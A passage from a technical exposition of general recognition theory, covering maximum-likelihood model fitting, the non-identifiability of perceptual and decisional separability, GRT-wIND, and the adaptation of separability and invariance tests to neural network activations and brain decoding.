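The wording of the grtools output reflects this asymmetry, since "NO" means that a property fails, while "yes" means only that it may hold. For the simulated observer, the output is "NO" for perceptual separability of emotion, "yes" for perceptual separability of gender, and "no?" for perceptual independence, which means that the result is unknown but the property may fail. Soto and colleagues caution that these summary analyses can give wrong answers, and they recommend fitting models as well.

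### Fitting a model to the whole table

A fitted model has to account for all 16 counts at once. For any choice of means, variances, correlations and bounds, GRT predicts the probability $P_{rs}$ of response $s$ to stimulus $r$. If $n_{rs}$ is the observed count, the log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

$$\log L = \sum_{r,s} n_{rs} \log P_{rs}$$

Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the parameter values that maximize this sum. The integrals for these probabilities have to be evaluated numerically, and grtools does this with a method from Ennis and Ashby (2003), *Fitting Decision Bound Models to Identification or Categorization Data*. The search can get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so the package runs it 10 times from slightly different starting values and keeps the best result.

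Four bivariate Gaussians have 20 parameters. We can choose the zero point and unit of each axis freely, which removes four, but the two straight bounds each add a position and a slope, which brings the full model back to 20. The confusion matrix has only 12 degrees of freedom, because each row has a fixed total and so its fourth count follows from the other three. Many different sets of parameters would therefore fit equally well.

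To reduce the number of parameters, grtools fixes every variance at 1 and assumes decisional separability. It then fits 12 models. The simplest assumes that all three properties hold and has 4 parameters. The most flexible allows any means and correlations and has 12 parameters.

Many of these models are nested, meaning that one is a special case of another. The larger model always fits at least as well, so we test whether the improvement in fit is greater than the extra parameters would produce by chance. If the smaller model is true, twice the difference in log-likelihood approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. Soto and colleagues give the log-likelihoods for the simulated observer, some of which are below.

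| Emotion separable? | Gender separable? | Correlations | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| No | Yes | Same for all faces | 7 | −1108.71 |
| Yes | Yes | Same for all faces | 5 | −1131.80 |
| No | Yes | None | 6 | −1178.99 |
| No | No | Same for all faces | 9 | −1108.09 |
| No | No | Different for each face | 12 | −1105.74 |

Requiring emotion to be separable too removes two parameters from the 7-parameter model, but gives a chi-squared statistic of 46.2, far above the 5% cut-off of 5.99. Dropping the correlation removes one parameter and gives a statistic of 140.6. Allowing gender to be non-separable adds two parameters and improves the fit by only 1.2 on the same scale. The 7-parameter model is therefore a reasonable choice.

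Researchers used to choose a model through a series of these tests, which often left several candidates. The package instead ranks all 12 models by the corrected Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises a model for each parameter. The package gives the 7-parameter model a weight of 1.00, which Soto and colleagues interpret as the probability that, of the models tested, this one is closest to the truth.

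That certainty depends on what counts as an observation. The correction adds $2k(k+1)/(n-k-1)$ for a model with $k$ parameters and $n$ observations, and the AIC values in the output correspond to $n = 16$, the number of cells. With $n = 1000$, the number of trials, the penalty on the larger models is much smaller and the weight drops to about 0.54. The other models with appreciable weight also have correlated percepts and emotion that isn't separable from gender, but it is less certain whether gender is separable from emotion and whether the correlation is the same for every face.

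The 12-parameter model matches the observed proportions almost perfectly because, for each face, we can choose the mean on the emotion axis to reproduce the share of "sad" answers, the mean on the gender axis to reproduce the share of "female" answers, and the correlation to reproduce how often the two occur together. This works for any confusion matrix from a 2×2 design that has no empty cells, so no such matrix can be evidence against decisional separability.

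### Redescribing a decision as a perception

Silbert and Thomas (2016), in *Identifiability and testability in GRT with Individual Differences*, restate their 2013 theorem showing exactly how a failure of decisional separability can be redescribed as a failure of perceptual separability. In the earlier one-dimensional example, raising the criterion from 1 to 1.8 for wide-eyed faces gives a hit rate of 0.579 and a false-alarm rate of 0.036. Keeping the criterion at 1 and lowering both means by 0.8 gives the same rates. Either way, the mean for the smiling mouth is 0.2 above the criterion and the mean for the straight mouth is 1.8 below it. The error rates depend only on these distances, so more trials would not help an experimenter tell which kind of separability failed.

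The theorem extends this to two dimensions with Gaussian distributions and straight bounds. Suppose the eye bound is horizontal and the mouth bound is the line $x_1 = 1 + 0.4x_2$. All the means are 0 or 2, the variances are 1 and the percepts are uncorrelated, so only decisional separability for the mouth fails. Now we replace the mouth coordinate with $x_1' = x_1 - 0.4x_2$ and leave the eye coordinate as it is. In matrix form,

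$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1' \\ x_2' \end{pmatrix} = T \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.4 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mu' = T\mu, \qquad \Sigma' = T\Sigma T^{\top}$$

This transformation, called a shear, slides each point sideways by an amount that depends on its height. The tilted bound becomes the vertical line $x_1' = 1$, so decisional separability holds. But the means for the two wide-eyed faces have moved 0.8 to the left, as in the one-dimensional example, so perceptual separability fails. Every face now has a correlation of −0.37, so perceptual independence fails too.

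The bounds moved along with the points, so no percept has crossed a bound and each response has the same probability as before. If the eye bound is tilted as well, we can rotate the whole space until that bound is horizontal and then apply a shear. Silbert and Thomas found the same basic problem in simulations with bounds made of several straight pieces.

The reverse doesn't always work. If wide eyes shift both mouths by the same amount, the four means form a parallelogram, which a shear can turn into the rectangle that perceptual separability requires. If wide eyes bring the two mouths closer together, the means form a trapezoid, which no linear transformation can turn into a rectangle. Even equal shifts must meet further conditions, and a published correction, *Technical clarification to Silbert and Thomas (2013)* (Thomas and Silbert, 2014), somewhat narrows the equivalence.

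A trapezoid still doesn't prove a perceptual failure, because a 2×2 design doesn't determine the variances either. With the criterion at 1, a smile with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 gives the same hit rate as one with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Silbert and Thomas prove that any model with unequal variances has an equivalent with all variances equal to 1 and different means. In the earlier example with d′ values of 1.86 and 2.29, fixing the variances at 1 would produce a trapezoid even though the mouth had perceptual separability.

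Collecting more kinds of response solves part of the problem. If observers rate each of two features on a three-point scale, the four stimuli give 32 degrees of freedom, and a model with decisional separability and free variances has 20 parameters, so the experimenter can estimate both means and variances. But if all the bounds on one dimension are parallel, a single shear can still straighten them all, so perceptual and decisional effects still cannot be distinguished. Designs with three levels on each dimension have the same limitation, and learning to identify nine stimuli can take people several days.

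Silbert and Thomas recommend assuming decisional separability in a 2×2 analysis and treating any conclusion about perception as conditional on it. They compare the assumption to fixing a model's zero point and unit. The analyst has to choose which directions count as the axes, and a model with decisional separability is always available. They acknowledge that this reason is only pragmatic. Soto and colleagues suggest using the grid instructions and matching response keys described earlier to make the assumption more plausible, but researchers still can't confirm from the errors that this worked.

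### Fitting many observers together

Soto, Ashby and others introduced GRT with individual differences (GRT-wIND) in 2015 to resolve this ambiguity by fitting all the observers in an experiment at once. The model assumes that observers share the same four perceptual distributions, apart from differences in attention ("universal perception"), but that each has their own decision bounds.

For person $k$, the model keeps the shared means and correlations but changes the variances:

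$$\sigma_{1,k}^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\kappa_k\lambda_k}, \qquad \sigma_{2,k}^2 = \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\kappa_k(1-\lambda_k)}$$

A higher $\kappa_k$ makes all of that person's percepts less noisy. The weight $\lambda_k$, between 0 and 1, divides attention between the dimensions. When $\lambda_k$ is 0.8, the person attends mostly to the mouth, and the standard deviation for the eyes doubles relative to that for the mouth.

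The shared distributions have 16 parameters, and each person adds six: $\kappa$, $\lambda$, and the position and slope of two bounds. With $N$ people, the model has $16 + 6N$ parameters and the data have $12N$ degrees of freedom, so fitting the model requires data from at least three people.

Suppose one person's decision bound for the mouth is vertical and another's is tilted. A shear that makes the second person's bound vertical tilts the first person's. If both people have the same perceptual distributions, they cannot both be described as having decisional separability, which makes the property testable.

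Soto and colleagues tried the method on simulated data from five observers. The data included failures of perceptual independence, of perceptual separability for one dimension, and of decisional separability for both. The tests detected every failure and correctly found the other dimension perceptually separable. But the data were generated from GRT-wIND, so they satisfied its assumption of universal perception. The results are therefore evidence that the fitting procedure works when that assumption holds.

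Results from real people are harder to interpret. Fitousi showed 30 people faces of angry and happy men and women for 40 milliseconds each, between masking patterns. Each person identified the emotion and gender on 600 trials, and overall accuracy was 67.6%. According to the GRT-wIND analysis, perceptual independence failed, as did perceptual and decisional separability on both dimensions. The correlations matched the stereotype, as they were positive for angry men (0.40) and happy women (0.72) and negative for happy men (−0.36) and angry women (−0.41). Fitousi took this as evidence that the association between anger and men has a strong perceptual component.

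The correlations may not come from perceptual noise, however. Each of the four stimuli was a set of ten photographs, and some of the angry men may have looked both angrier and more masculine than others. Pooling the photographs would then produce a correlation even if perceptual independence held for each one. The results for decisional separability are also uncertain, because the tests have 24 degrees of freedom, whereas one slope for each of 30 people should give 30. Since the model doesn't estimate an average decision bound, Fitousi couldn't tell whether the decisional effects contributed to the stereotyped errors.

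### The dispute over universal perception

Silbert and Thomas object that GRT-wIND avoids the original problem only by assumption. Applying a different transformation to each person can straighten everyone's bounds, although no single transformation can. Everyone then has decisional separability, and people differ in how they perceive the faces. This new description has the same number of parameters as the original and predicts the same responses.

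In the case of the vertical and tilted bounds, both people may see the faces the same way, but one is more reluctant to report a smile when the eyes look wide. Or they may decide the same way, but wide eyes make the mouth look less smiling to one of them. GRT-wIND assumes the second description is false, and we can't check that assumption with the 2×2 data.

Both sides agree that if universal perception is violated, there is an equivalent model in which decisional separability holds for everyone. The 2015 paper on GRT-wIND already said this, and Silbert and Thomas quote it. They disagree about how far to rely on the assumption of universal perception. In their 2017 tutorial, Soto and colleagues still recommend GRT-wIND as the only way to separate perceptual from decisional processes in a 2×2 identification task. Silbert and Thomas think the assumption needs independent support, perhaps from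 other tasks.

They doubt that it holds generally, because studies of speech and face perception have found that correlations vary considerably between people. But this variation isn't decisive either, because people with differently tilted decision bounds could appear to have different correlations even if they perceived the stimuli in the same way. In the shear example, an experimenter who assumes decisional separability would mistake a tilted bound for a correlation of −0.37.

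The mathematical objection is correct, so a finding from GRT-wIND that an effect is "decisional" is only as credible as the assumption that people perceive the stimuli alike. That assumption may be reasonable for simple stimuli and people with similar experience, but it is riskier for unfamiliar dimensions that people have to learn during the experiment.

### Tests for Garner's sorting task

The grtools package can also analyse Garner's sorting task. It tests for Garner interference in accuracy and response times. It also has two tests that use only one kind of block, normally the filtering block, so other differences between the blocks can't distort their results.

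One of these tests, marginal response invariance, checks whether, for example, people identify sadness equally accurately in men's and women's faces. The other, marginal response time invariance, compares the whole distribution of response times for correct answers. It assumes that people respond faster when a percept is farther from the decision bound. If both kinds of separability hold, the distributions should be the same for men's and women's faces.

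Soto and colleagues consider the response-time test the strongest for this task because it can detect differences in the distributions' shape or spread as well as their average. It also works when people make almost no errors. But like the other Garner tests, it can't determine whether a failure is perceptual or decisional. They recommend running the sorting task alongside an identification experiment to check that the results agree. The results did not fully agree in Fitousi's study, where the same faces produced no Garner interference in a separate group of 28 people, although a GRT-wIND analysis showed failures of both perceptual and decisional separability.

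### Too few errors, too few trials and the wrong noise

An identification experiment needs errors, because an observer who is always right provides no information about how the features interact. Soto and colleagues recommend an error rate of about 25–35%. They advise excluding people who perform near chance or almost perfectly, and leaving out the early trials because the theory doesn't model learning.

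Very low error rates can also distort the statistics. Because $z$ is infinite for a proportion of 0, grtools replaces 0 with $10^{-10}$, which gives a $z$ of −6.36, and issues a warning. A single false alarm in 250 trials would give a $z$ of −2.65. One response can therefore change d′ by 3.7, more than four times the simulated observer's d′ for judgements of emotion in male faces.

With few trials, a test may pass only because it can't detect a difference. If the true response rates are near 70%, the difference between two observed rates has a standard error of about 4 percentage points with 250 trials per stimulus, and about 9 points with 50. An experimenter with 50 trials would usually miss a real difference of 10 points. To gauge how often the tests fail when they shouldn't, an experimenter can include a pair of dimensions that other research has found to be separable, such as shape and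 colour.

Finally, d′ measures the distance between two distributions correctly only if the noise is Gaussian. Suppose the noise follows a logistic distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. With a scale of 1, means of 0 and 2 and a criterion of 1, the Gaussian formula gives a d′ of 1.23. If the observer moves the criterion to 3, the formula gives 1.05, although the distributions haven't changed. An experimenter could mistake this decisional shift for a loss of sensitivity.

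The test of report independence can also miss dependence when the noise isn't Gaussian. In the earlier example of percepts spread evenly around a ring, two perpendicular bounds that cross at its centre give each of the four responses a probability of 25%, so the answers are independent even though the percepts are not.

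## How the tests are carried over to a neural network

GRT relies on perceptual noise, but a trained classifier normally has none. The same image produces the same activations and logits every time, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware.

With one image per face and no noise, each "distribution" is a single point, so the tests are uninformative. Every row of the confusion matrix has all its counts in one cell, so d′ is infinite or undefined. Perceptual independence holds automatically, because a constant is statistically independent of everything. Perceptual separability would require the evidence for a smile to be exactly equal for narrow and wide eyes, which almost never happens in a real network. When the two values differ, there is no scale for judging whether the difference is large.

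The experimenter therefore has to introduce some variation, and the choice determines what the "perceptual distribution" describes.

### Four sources of variation

| Source | What changes between trials | What the distribution describes |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Random numbers added to one image | The spread of the evidence when that image is slightly corrupted |
| Varied exemplars | The picture used for a given combination of features | The spread of the evidence over different pictures of the same kind |
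| Test-time dropout | Which units are switched off | The spread of the evidence when parts of the network are missing |
| Separately trained networks | The random starting weights and the order of the training images | The differences between members of a population of networks |

Pixel noise is the closest to GRT's own definition because the face itself stays the same. But the experimenter chooses the amount of noise, and when it is small, the spread of the evidence is proportional to it, so halving the noise doubles every d′. A d′ of 2 for the mouth therefore means little on its own. The ratio of d′ for narrow-eyed faces to d′ for wide-eyed faces is more useful because the amount of noise cancels out. With heavy noise, the images no longer resemble anything the network was trained on.

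Varied exemplars are closer to what a classifier encounters in use, but the distribution then mixes properties of the network with properties of the pictures, as it may have done with the sets of photographs in Fitousi's experiment.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but an experimenter can leave it on, and the same image then gives a different output each time. This noise arises inside the network, which makes it more like the noise in neurons. But the network lacks this noise in ordinary use, and the effects of the noise depend on which layers have dropout and how many units it switches off.

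Separately trained networks are more like different people than like different trials. If mouth and eye values are correlated over a hundred networks, the reason may be that some networks produce larger numbers for everything. GRT's distributions describe one observer, so it makes more sense to analyse each network separately, using one of the other sources of noise, and then check whether the result is the same in all of them.

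### The verdict on perceptual independence

A small example shows how much the choice of noise matters for perceptual independence. Suppose a network has three units, with activations $M$, $E$ and $C$, that respond to the mouth, the eyes and the cheeks. The experimenter reads out the two features as

$$\hat{A} = M + \tfrac{1}{2}C, \qquad \hat{B} = E + \tfrac{1}{2}C$$

Suppose first that pixel noise gives each unit independent noise with a variance of 1. The readouts share the cheek unit, so their covariance is 0.25. Each readout has a variance of 1.25, so their correlation is 0.2 and perceptual independence fails.

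If the experimenter instead uses photographs, broader smiles may come with narrower eyes. Suppose that $M$ and $E$ have equal variances and a correlation of −0.6 across the photographs of one kind of face, and that the cheeks are the same in all of them. The correlation between the readouts is then also −0.6. Perceptual independence fails again, but this time the correlation is negative and comes from the photographs.

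With dropout, whether the readouts are independent depends on the face. If the cheek unit is at zero for a particular face, switching it off changes nothing. Dropout switches the other two units off independently, so the readouts are independent for that face.

With the same network and readouts, the correlation is 0.2, −0.6 or 0, depending on the source of variation, so a claim that a network has or lacks perceptual independence is incomplete unless it names that source. To test whether the network itself mixes the features, pixel noise on a fixed image is a better choice than a set of photographs.

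Perceptual separability is less sensitive to the choice of noise. If wide eyes raise a linear network's mouth readout by half a unit, they do so on average with any amount of pixel noise. But the noise still determines how large the shift is in standard deviations, and in a nonlinear network it can also change the means.

### From images to distributions

A full test on a network has six steps.

1. Choose two dimensions and at least two levels of each.
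2. Render every combination. Graphics software can apply the same thousand random positions, sizes and lighting conditions to all four kinds of face, so that they differ only in the eyes and mouth.
3. Choose a layer and decide how to summarise its activations, including whether to average them over image positions.
4. Train one readout for each dimension on part of the images, with equal numbers of all four combinations. If most of the smiling faces in this set had wide eyes, the mouth readout would learn to count wide eyes as evidence of a smile.
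5. Pass the remaining images through the network, with whatever noise the experiment uses. Each image gives a mouth value and an eye value, so each kind of face gives a cloud of points. Cutting each dimension at a fixed value turns the clouds into a confusion matrix.
6. Compare the clouds to test perceptual separability, and look within each cloud to test perceptual independence.

In experiments on people, researchers have to infer the perceptual distributions from errors. In a network, they can observe the distributions directly, which removes the ambiguity between failures of perceptual and decisional separability in 2×2 designs. The readouts define the axes, and a fixed cut-off on each one guarantees decisional separability. The confusion matrix is still useful for comparing a network with people, but it contains less information than the distributions.

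The ambiguity returns if the experimenter has only the network's choice among four responses, because the network's decision bounds may be tilted. A result from the six steps applies to the chosen readouts, and a different readout of the same layer could give a different result. We therefore need to know what a readout can reveal about the layer.

### Encoding and decoding separability

Soto, Vucovich and Ashby (2018) worked out this relationship for brains in *Linking signal detection theory and encoding models to reveal independent neural representations*. They describe the brain's response to a stimulus as a list of numbers $\mathbf{r}$, one for each "channel". A channel is a neuron or a group of neurons that respond most strongly to similar stimuli. In a network, $\mathbf{r}$ can be the activations of a layer.

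The mouth has encoding separability from the eyes if

$$p(\mathbf{r} \mid A_iB_1) = p(\mathbf{r} \mid A_iB_2) \quad \text{for all } \mathbf{r} \text{ and } i$$

In other words, the channels respond to a given mouth in the same way whatever the eyes look like. This can fail because the eyes change a channel's average response or its noise.

A readout, or decoder, turns the responses into a single estimate of the mouth. Most are linear:

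$$\hat{A} = \beta + \mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ holds one weight for each channel, and $\beta$ is a constant. Decoding separability holds if

$$p(\hat{A} \mid A_iB_1) = p(\hat{A} \mid A_iB_2) \quad \text{for all } \hat{A} \text{ and } i$$

If encoding separability holds, the responses have the same distribution for narrow and wide eyes. Applying the same decoder to identical distributions gives identical results, so decoding separability must hold too. Therefore, if decoding separability fails, encoding separability must also fail. This holds for any decoder, even a very inaccurate one, as long as the experimenter uses the same decoder for narrow-eyed and wide-eyed faces.

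The converse fails because a readout can stay the same when the responses change. Suppose two units have average activations of (2, 1) for a straight mouth with narrow eyes and (3, 0) for a straight mouth with wide eyes. A readout that adds the two activations gives 3 for both faces, even though the activations differ. A readout that subtracts the second activation from the first gives 1 for narrow eyes and 3 for wide eyes.

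More generally, if a change in the eyes shifts the average responses by $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, the mean of the readout stays the same whenever $\mathbf{b}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\delta} = 0$. In a layer of 1,000 units, the weights satisfying this equation form a 999-dimensional space, so the shift leaves the means of infinitely many readouts unchanged. The converse would hold if every pattern of activity gave a different readout value, but a linear readout can't do this because it reduces many numbers to one.

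If a percept is what the brain decodes from its own neurons, GRT's perceptual separability is decoding separability for the brain's own decoder. A failure of perceptual separability in a behavioural experiment therefore implies a failure of encoding separability somewhere in the brain. To test perceptual separability directly from neural activity, researchers would need to record all the neurons that encode the dimension and know how the brain decodes them. Soto and colleagues consider both conditions very difficult to meet.

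In a network trained to report the mouth, the experimenter can record every unit in the last hidden layer and also knows the network's readout, which is the set of weights that turns those activations into logits. A network trained on other classes has no readout for the mouth, so the experimenter must supply one, and any result depends on it.

Encoding separability automatically fails for a whole layer that represents both the mouth and the eyes, because the layer's activations differ between narrow-eyed and wide-eyed faces. This happens even if one group of units responds only to the mouth and another only to the eyes. The definition is only useful for the units that encode the mouth, which the experimenter should identify with separate images before testing them. For a whole layer, it is more useful to ask whether a particular readout is separable, or whether the eyes change the effect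 of the mouth.

### Comparing the whole distribution of decoded values

Soto and colleagues also devised a test of decoding separability. They train a linear classifier to recognise, say, sad faces, and then record each trial's position along the direction that best separates sad from neutral. They draw a smooth curve through the values for each kind of face. If separability holds, sad faces of one person should give the same curve as sad faces of another. The test statistic adds up the absolute differences between the two curves at 1,000 points, and does the same for neutral faces:

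$$DDS = \sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{k=1}^{1000} \left|\hat{p}_{i1}(\hat{A}_k) - \hat{p}_{i2}(\hat{A}_k)\right|$$

Even if separability holds, the estimated curves will differ slightly by chance. To measure how much, the researchers shuffle the person labels 200 times, keeping the expression labels fixed, and recompute the statistic each time. The test result is the rank of the real statistic among those from the shuffled data.

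This test can detect differences that accuracy would miss, such as a change in both the mean and the standard deviation that leaves the hit rate the same.

Their own application of the test gave weak results. In a functional MRI (fMRI) experiment, 21 people identified four briefly flashed faces, which combined two identities with a neutral or sad expression. An earlier GRT study with the same faces had found that expression was perceptually separable from identity, but not the reverse. The whole-brain analysis found no significant failures of decoding separability for either identity or expression. The researchers then compared the two directly and found a region in the left temporal lobe where identity violated separability more than expression did. This matches the behavioural asymmetry, but they call the comparison exploratory, and the mathematical results don't depend on it.

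### The interaction contrast

A simpler statistic compares the average activations for the four faces. If $h_{ij}$ is the average activation for mouth $i$ and eyes $j$, either for one unit or for a whole layer, the interaction contrast is

$$h_{11} - h_{12} - h_{21} + h_{22} = (h_{22} - h_{12}) - (h_{21} - h_{11})$$

The right-hand side is the effect of changing the mouth when the eyes are wide, minus its effect when the eyes are narrow. Swapping the roles of the eyes and mouth gives the same number. For the unit in the first section whose values were 0, 1, 3 and 5, the contrast is $0 - 1 - 3 + 5 = 1$.

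If the mouth has encoding separability from the eyes, then $h_{11} = h_{12}$ and $h_{21} = h_{22}$, so the contrast is zero. It is also zero if the eyes have encoding separability from the mouth. A nonzero contrast therefore means that, for these units, neither feature has encoding separability from the other.

A zero contrast is much weaker evidence. It shows only that the average effects of the two features are additive at that layer, for those levels. If the last value were 4 instead of 5, the contrast would be zero, but wide eyes would still raise the evidence for both mouths by 1, so the unit would not be separable. The contrast also does not measure changes in variance or correlation. If it is +1 for half of the images and −1 for the other half, the average is zero although the features interact in every image. When the four faces in each set share the same position and lighting, the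 experimenter can avoid this cancellation by computing the contrast for each set and then averaging the absolute values.

A contrast of zero at one layer can become nonzero at the next, because many networks replace negative numbers with zero between layers. If the four values before this step are −1, 0, 0 and 1, the contrast is 0. Afterwards the values are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the contrast is 1.

Soto and colleagues discuss the same comparison under the name "pattern difference invariance". It follows from a statistical method for brain imaging by Allefeld and Haynes, although nobody had used it to study independence. They prove that the contrast can be zero even when encoding separability fails. In their proof, the second feature changes the neurons' responses at only one level of the first, and the imaging signal mixes those responses so that the change cancels out. This can't happen if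 the experimenter has the activation of every unit, because the contrast then equals the change. But even with every activation, the contrast is zero when wide eyes shift the responses to both mouths equally.

A nonzero contrast may also come from the images, so it is worth computing the contrast on the raw pixels first. If the eyes and mouth occupy different pixels, this contrast is exactly zero, and any interaction must arise in the network. With shape and colour, however, one shape may cover a pixel that the other doesn't. Changing the colour then alters that pixel for the first shape only, so the contrast is already nonzero in the images.

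### When a readout generalises to a new context

Another common method, which neuroscientists call cross-classification, is to train a readout in one context and test it in another. For example, an experimenter could train a mouth readout on narrow-eyed faces and test it on wide-eyed ones. If accuracy in the new context is above chance, neuroscientists usually conclude that the brain represents the feature invariantly, or at least tolerates the change.

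A readout trained on narrow-eyed faces can classify every mouth correctly on wide-eyed faces even when the eyes affect the evidence for the mouth. The unit with values 0, 1, 3 and 5 is an example. On narrow-eyed faces its value is 0 for a straight mouth and 3 for a smile, so the readout might put its cut-off at 1.5. On wide-eyed faces the values are 1 and 5, which fall on the correct sides of that cut-off.

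*Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests of invariant and configural neural representation* (Soto and Narasiwodeyar, 2023) places representations on a continuum from completely invariant, where neurons' responses to a feature don't change with the context, to completely context-specific, where they change entirely. Above-chance decoding accuracy in a new context is evidence only against complete specificity. A significant change in accuracy, or in the distribution of decoded values, is evidence only against complete invariance.

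The researchers tested this in the primary visual cortex (V1), where earlier research had established that the representations of position and orientation are not invariant to each other. Five people each spent about eight hours in an fMRI scanner viewing striped patterns in four positions and four orientations. The researchers trained a linear classifier to decode one property with the other held constant, then tested it on separate trials in which the other varied.

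A classifier trained to tell two positions apart at one orientation was highly accurate at all the others. Cross-classification was significant for every participant in every test, and accuracy did not drop significantly. Researchers would normally conclude, wrongly, from significant cross-classification that position is invariant to orientation. The test that compares whole distributions found failures of invariance in 17 of 20 analyses, including at least one for every participant.

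The results for decoding orientation were less clear. In eight analyses the classifier could decode orientation at the position it was trained on, and in two of those it also performed above chance at new positions. That is more than the expected 5% of false positives, but with only eight analyses the excess was not quite significant ($p = 0.051$). A simple comparison of accuracies detected every failure of invariance in those eight analyses, while the distribution test detected failures in eight of all ten analyses. So the distribution test isn't always more sensitive in real data.

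Soto and Narasiwodeyar recommend running a test against each extreme, invariance and specificity. If only the test against specificity is significant, the representation is probably invariant or tolerant. If only the test against invariance is significant, the representation is probably context-sensitive or context-specific. Otherwise the results are inconclusive. For position in V1, both tests were significant, so the result was inconclusive, which is better than a false claim of invariance.

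### Why brain recordings can look invariant

The false positives arise partly because fMRI measures activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. Suppose one set of neurons responds to a feature in the first context and an entirely different set responds in the second. If each voxel contains a similar mixture of both sets, its total activity will be the same in both contexts, so the voxels will appear invariant even though the neurons are completely context-specific.

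If the neurons respond identically in both contexts, any fixed way of combining their responses also gives identical results, so the combination can't create a false difference. Evidence against invariance can therefore be sound even when evidence for it is not. But if changing the context alters the relationship between neural activity and blood flow, the combination is no longer fixed, and fMRI could show a difference that isn't present in the neurons.

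V1 may contain some neurons that are invariant to orientation, so Soto and Narasiwodeyar also simulated completely context-specific neurons. In one simulation, they chose how voxels combine neurons' responses so that the two contexts looked similar. Cross-classification wrongly suggested tolerance far more than 5% of the time at every noise level where decoding worked.

They defend this choice with a calculation. With ten channels per context and four stimuli, each voxel has 20 weights, which must satisfy four equations to produce exact false invariance. This leaves a 16-dimensional space of solutions, and they conclude that the large majority of possible measurement models would produce false invariance. This doesn't follow, because weights chosen at random would almost never produce exact invariance. A 16-dimensional subspace has no volume in a 20-dimensional space, just as a plane has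 no volume in three-dimensional space.

Their other simulation is more convincing. Two separate sets of neurons had the same preferences, and the mixture in each voxel differed randomly between contexts. Cross-classification gave a false positive almost every time when these differences were small, and in about 30% of cases when they were very large. Adding the distribution test eliminated these false positives, although the researchers warn that the test will be less sensitive with real data than in their simulations.

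### What carries over to networks

These studies were all about brains, but their logical results also apply to networks because they hold for any list of random numbers and any fixed function of it. A failure of decoding separability is therefore evidence that a network's activations depend on the other feature, but successful decoding in a new context isn't evidence that they don't.

The false positives caused by voxels can be avoided in a network, because an experimenter can record each unit separately. Suppose one unit has a value of 3 for a smile with narrow eyes, another has a value of 3 for a smile with wide eyes, and both are 0 otherwise. If a standard readout starts from zero weights and is trained on narrow-eyed faces, it gives the second unit no weight, because that unit is always 0 during training. On wide-eyed faces the first unit is always 0, so the readout performs at chance.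 This result is correct, because each unit responds to a smile only with one type of eyes.

The problem returns if the experimenter averages the two units. The average is 1.5 for a smile and 0 for a straight mouth in both contexts, so the readout generalises perfectly. Averaging a feature map over image positions has the same effect when the context is position. Each unit may respond only to a mouth in one place, but their average is nearly the same wherever the mouth appears. Some networks do this averaging before the last layer. The invariance is then real at the last layer, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to earlier layers.

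Networks also make it easy to collect very large samples. With a hundred thousand images, even a trivial difference between two distributions will be statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters more than the $p$-value. Soto and Narasiwodeyar propose an invariance coefficient, which is the area where two distributions overlap divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for distributions that don't overlap to 1 for identical distributions. If wide eyes shift the evidence for a smile by 0.8 standard deviations, the coefficient is 0.53.

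In their simulation, the coefficient computed directly from the neurons tracked the amount of change they had introduced into the neural code well ($r = -0.77$). When they estimated it from simulated voxels, even the better version explained only 14% of the variation in the neural coefficient. An experimenter with direct access to a network's units avoids that loss, but estimating the overlap of distributions over thousands of units is still difficult. Computing the coefficient on a single readout's values is much easier.

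### Finding the parts of the image that interact

None of these tests identifies which part of an image is responsible for an interaction. For that, we can use the linear-nonlinear observer model, which is the model that Soto links to GRT in *An observer model version of general recognition theory*. The observer compares an image $\mathbf{s}$ with an internal template $\mathbf{t}$, which has one weight for each pixel:

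$$d = \mathbf{t} \cdot (\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{n}) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mathbf{n}$ is noise added to the image and $\varepsilon$ is noise inside the observer. The observer multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds the results and responds according to whether $d$ exceeds a threshold. Soto defines template separability as using the same template for the mouth whatever the eyes look like.

Template separability doesn't guarantee perceptual separability. With a fixed template, changing the eyes shifts the average of $d$ by the template multiplied by the change in the image. Perceptual separability therefore requires

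$$\mathbf{t} \cdot (\mathbf{s}_{11} - \mathbf{s}_{12}) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbf{t} \cdot (\mathbf{s}_{21} - \mathbf{s}_{22}) = 0$$

For example, suppose an image has three regions (eyes, cheeks and mouth) and the template's weights are 0, 0.5 and 1. If widening the eyes changes only the eye region, $d$ stays the same. If it also raises the cheek value by 0.4, $d$ rises by 0.2 and perceptual separability fails. The observer uses the same template for both faces, so the interaction comes from the way the images were made.

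Soto argues that this may explain some puzzling results in people. Researchers using GRT had found that the orientation of a line was not separable from the size of a circle. The model reproduces this result with a single orientation template for all sizes, so the stimuli alone could explain it. According to Soto, the same problem is common in research on faces.

The 2020 presentation of *An observer model version of general recognition theory* adds that perceptual separability can also occur without template separability. In the three-region example, the observer might give the cheeks a weight of 0.5 for narrow-eyed faces and −0.5 for wide-eyed ones. If the cheek value is zero in every image, this change in weight does not affect the average of $d$. It also does not affect the variance if the pixel noise is independent and has the same variance everywhere. An experimenter who compared only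 the distributions of $d$ would not notice that the template had changed.

Researchers can estimate the template with a classification image. They add random noise to a face over thousands of trials, average the noise patterns that led to the response "smiling", and subtract the average of those that led to "straight". Pixels that influence the response stand out in the resulting map. Researchers make one map for narrow-eyed faces and another for wide-eyed faces, and the difference between the two shows which parts of the image the observer uses differently depending on eye width.

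Soto developed this approach for human observers, but the same procedure works with pixel noise and a network. With a network, we can also take a shortcut by calculating the gradient, which is how much a small change in each pixel would change the mouth readout. The gradient is the template if the network is linear, but it varies from image to image if the network is nonlinear. In the nonlinear case, if the noise is Gaussian and independent for each pixel, averaging noise patterns weighted by the readout gives the average gradient around the face, multiplied by the noise variance.

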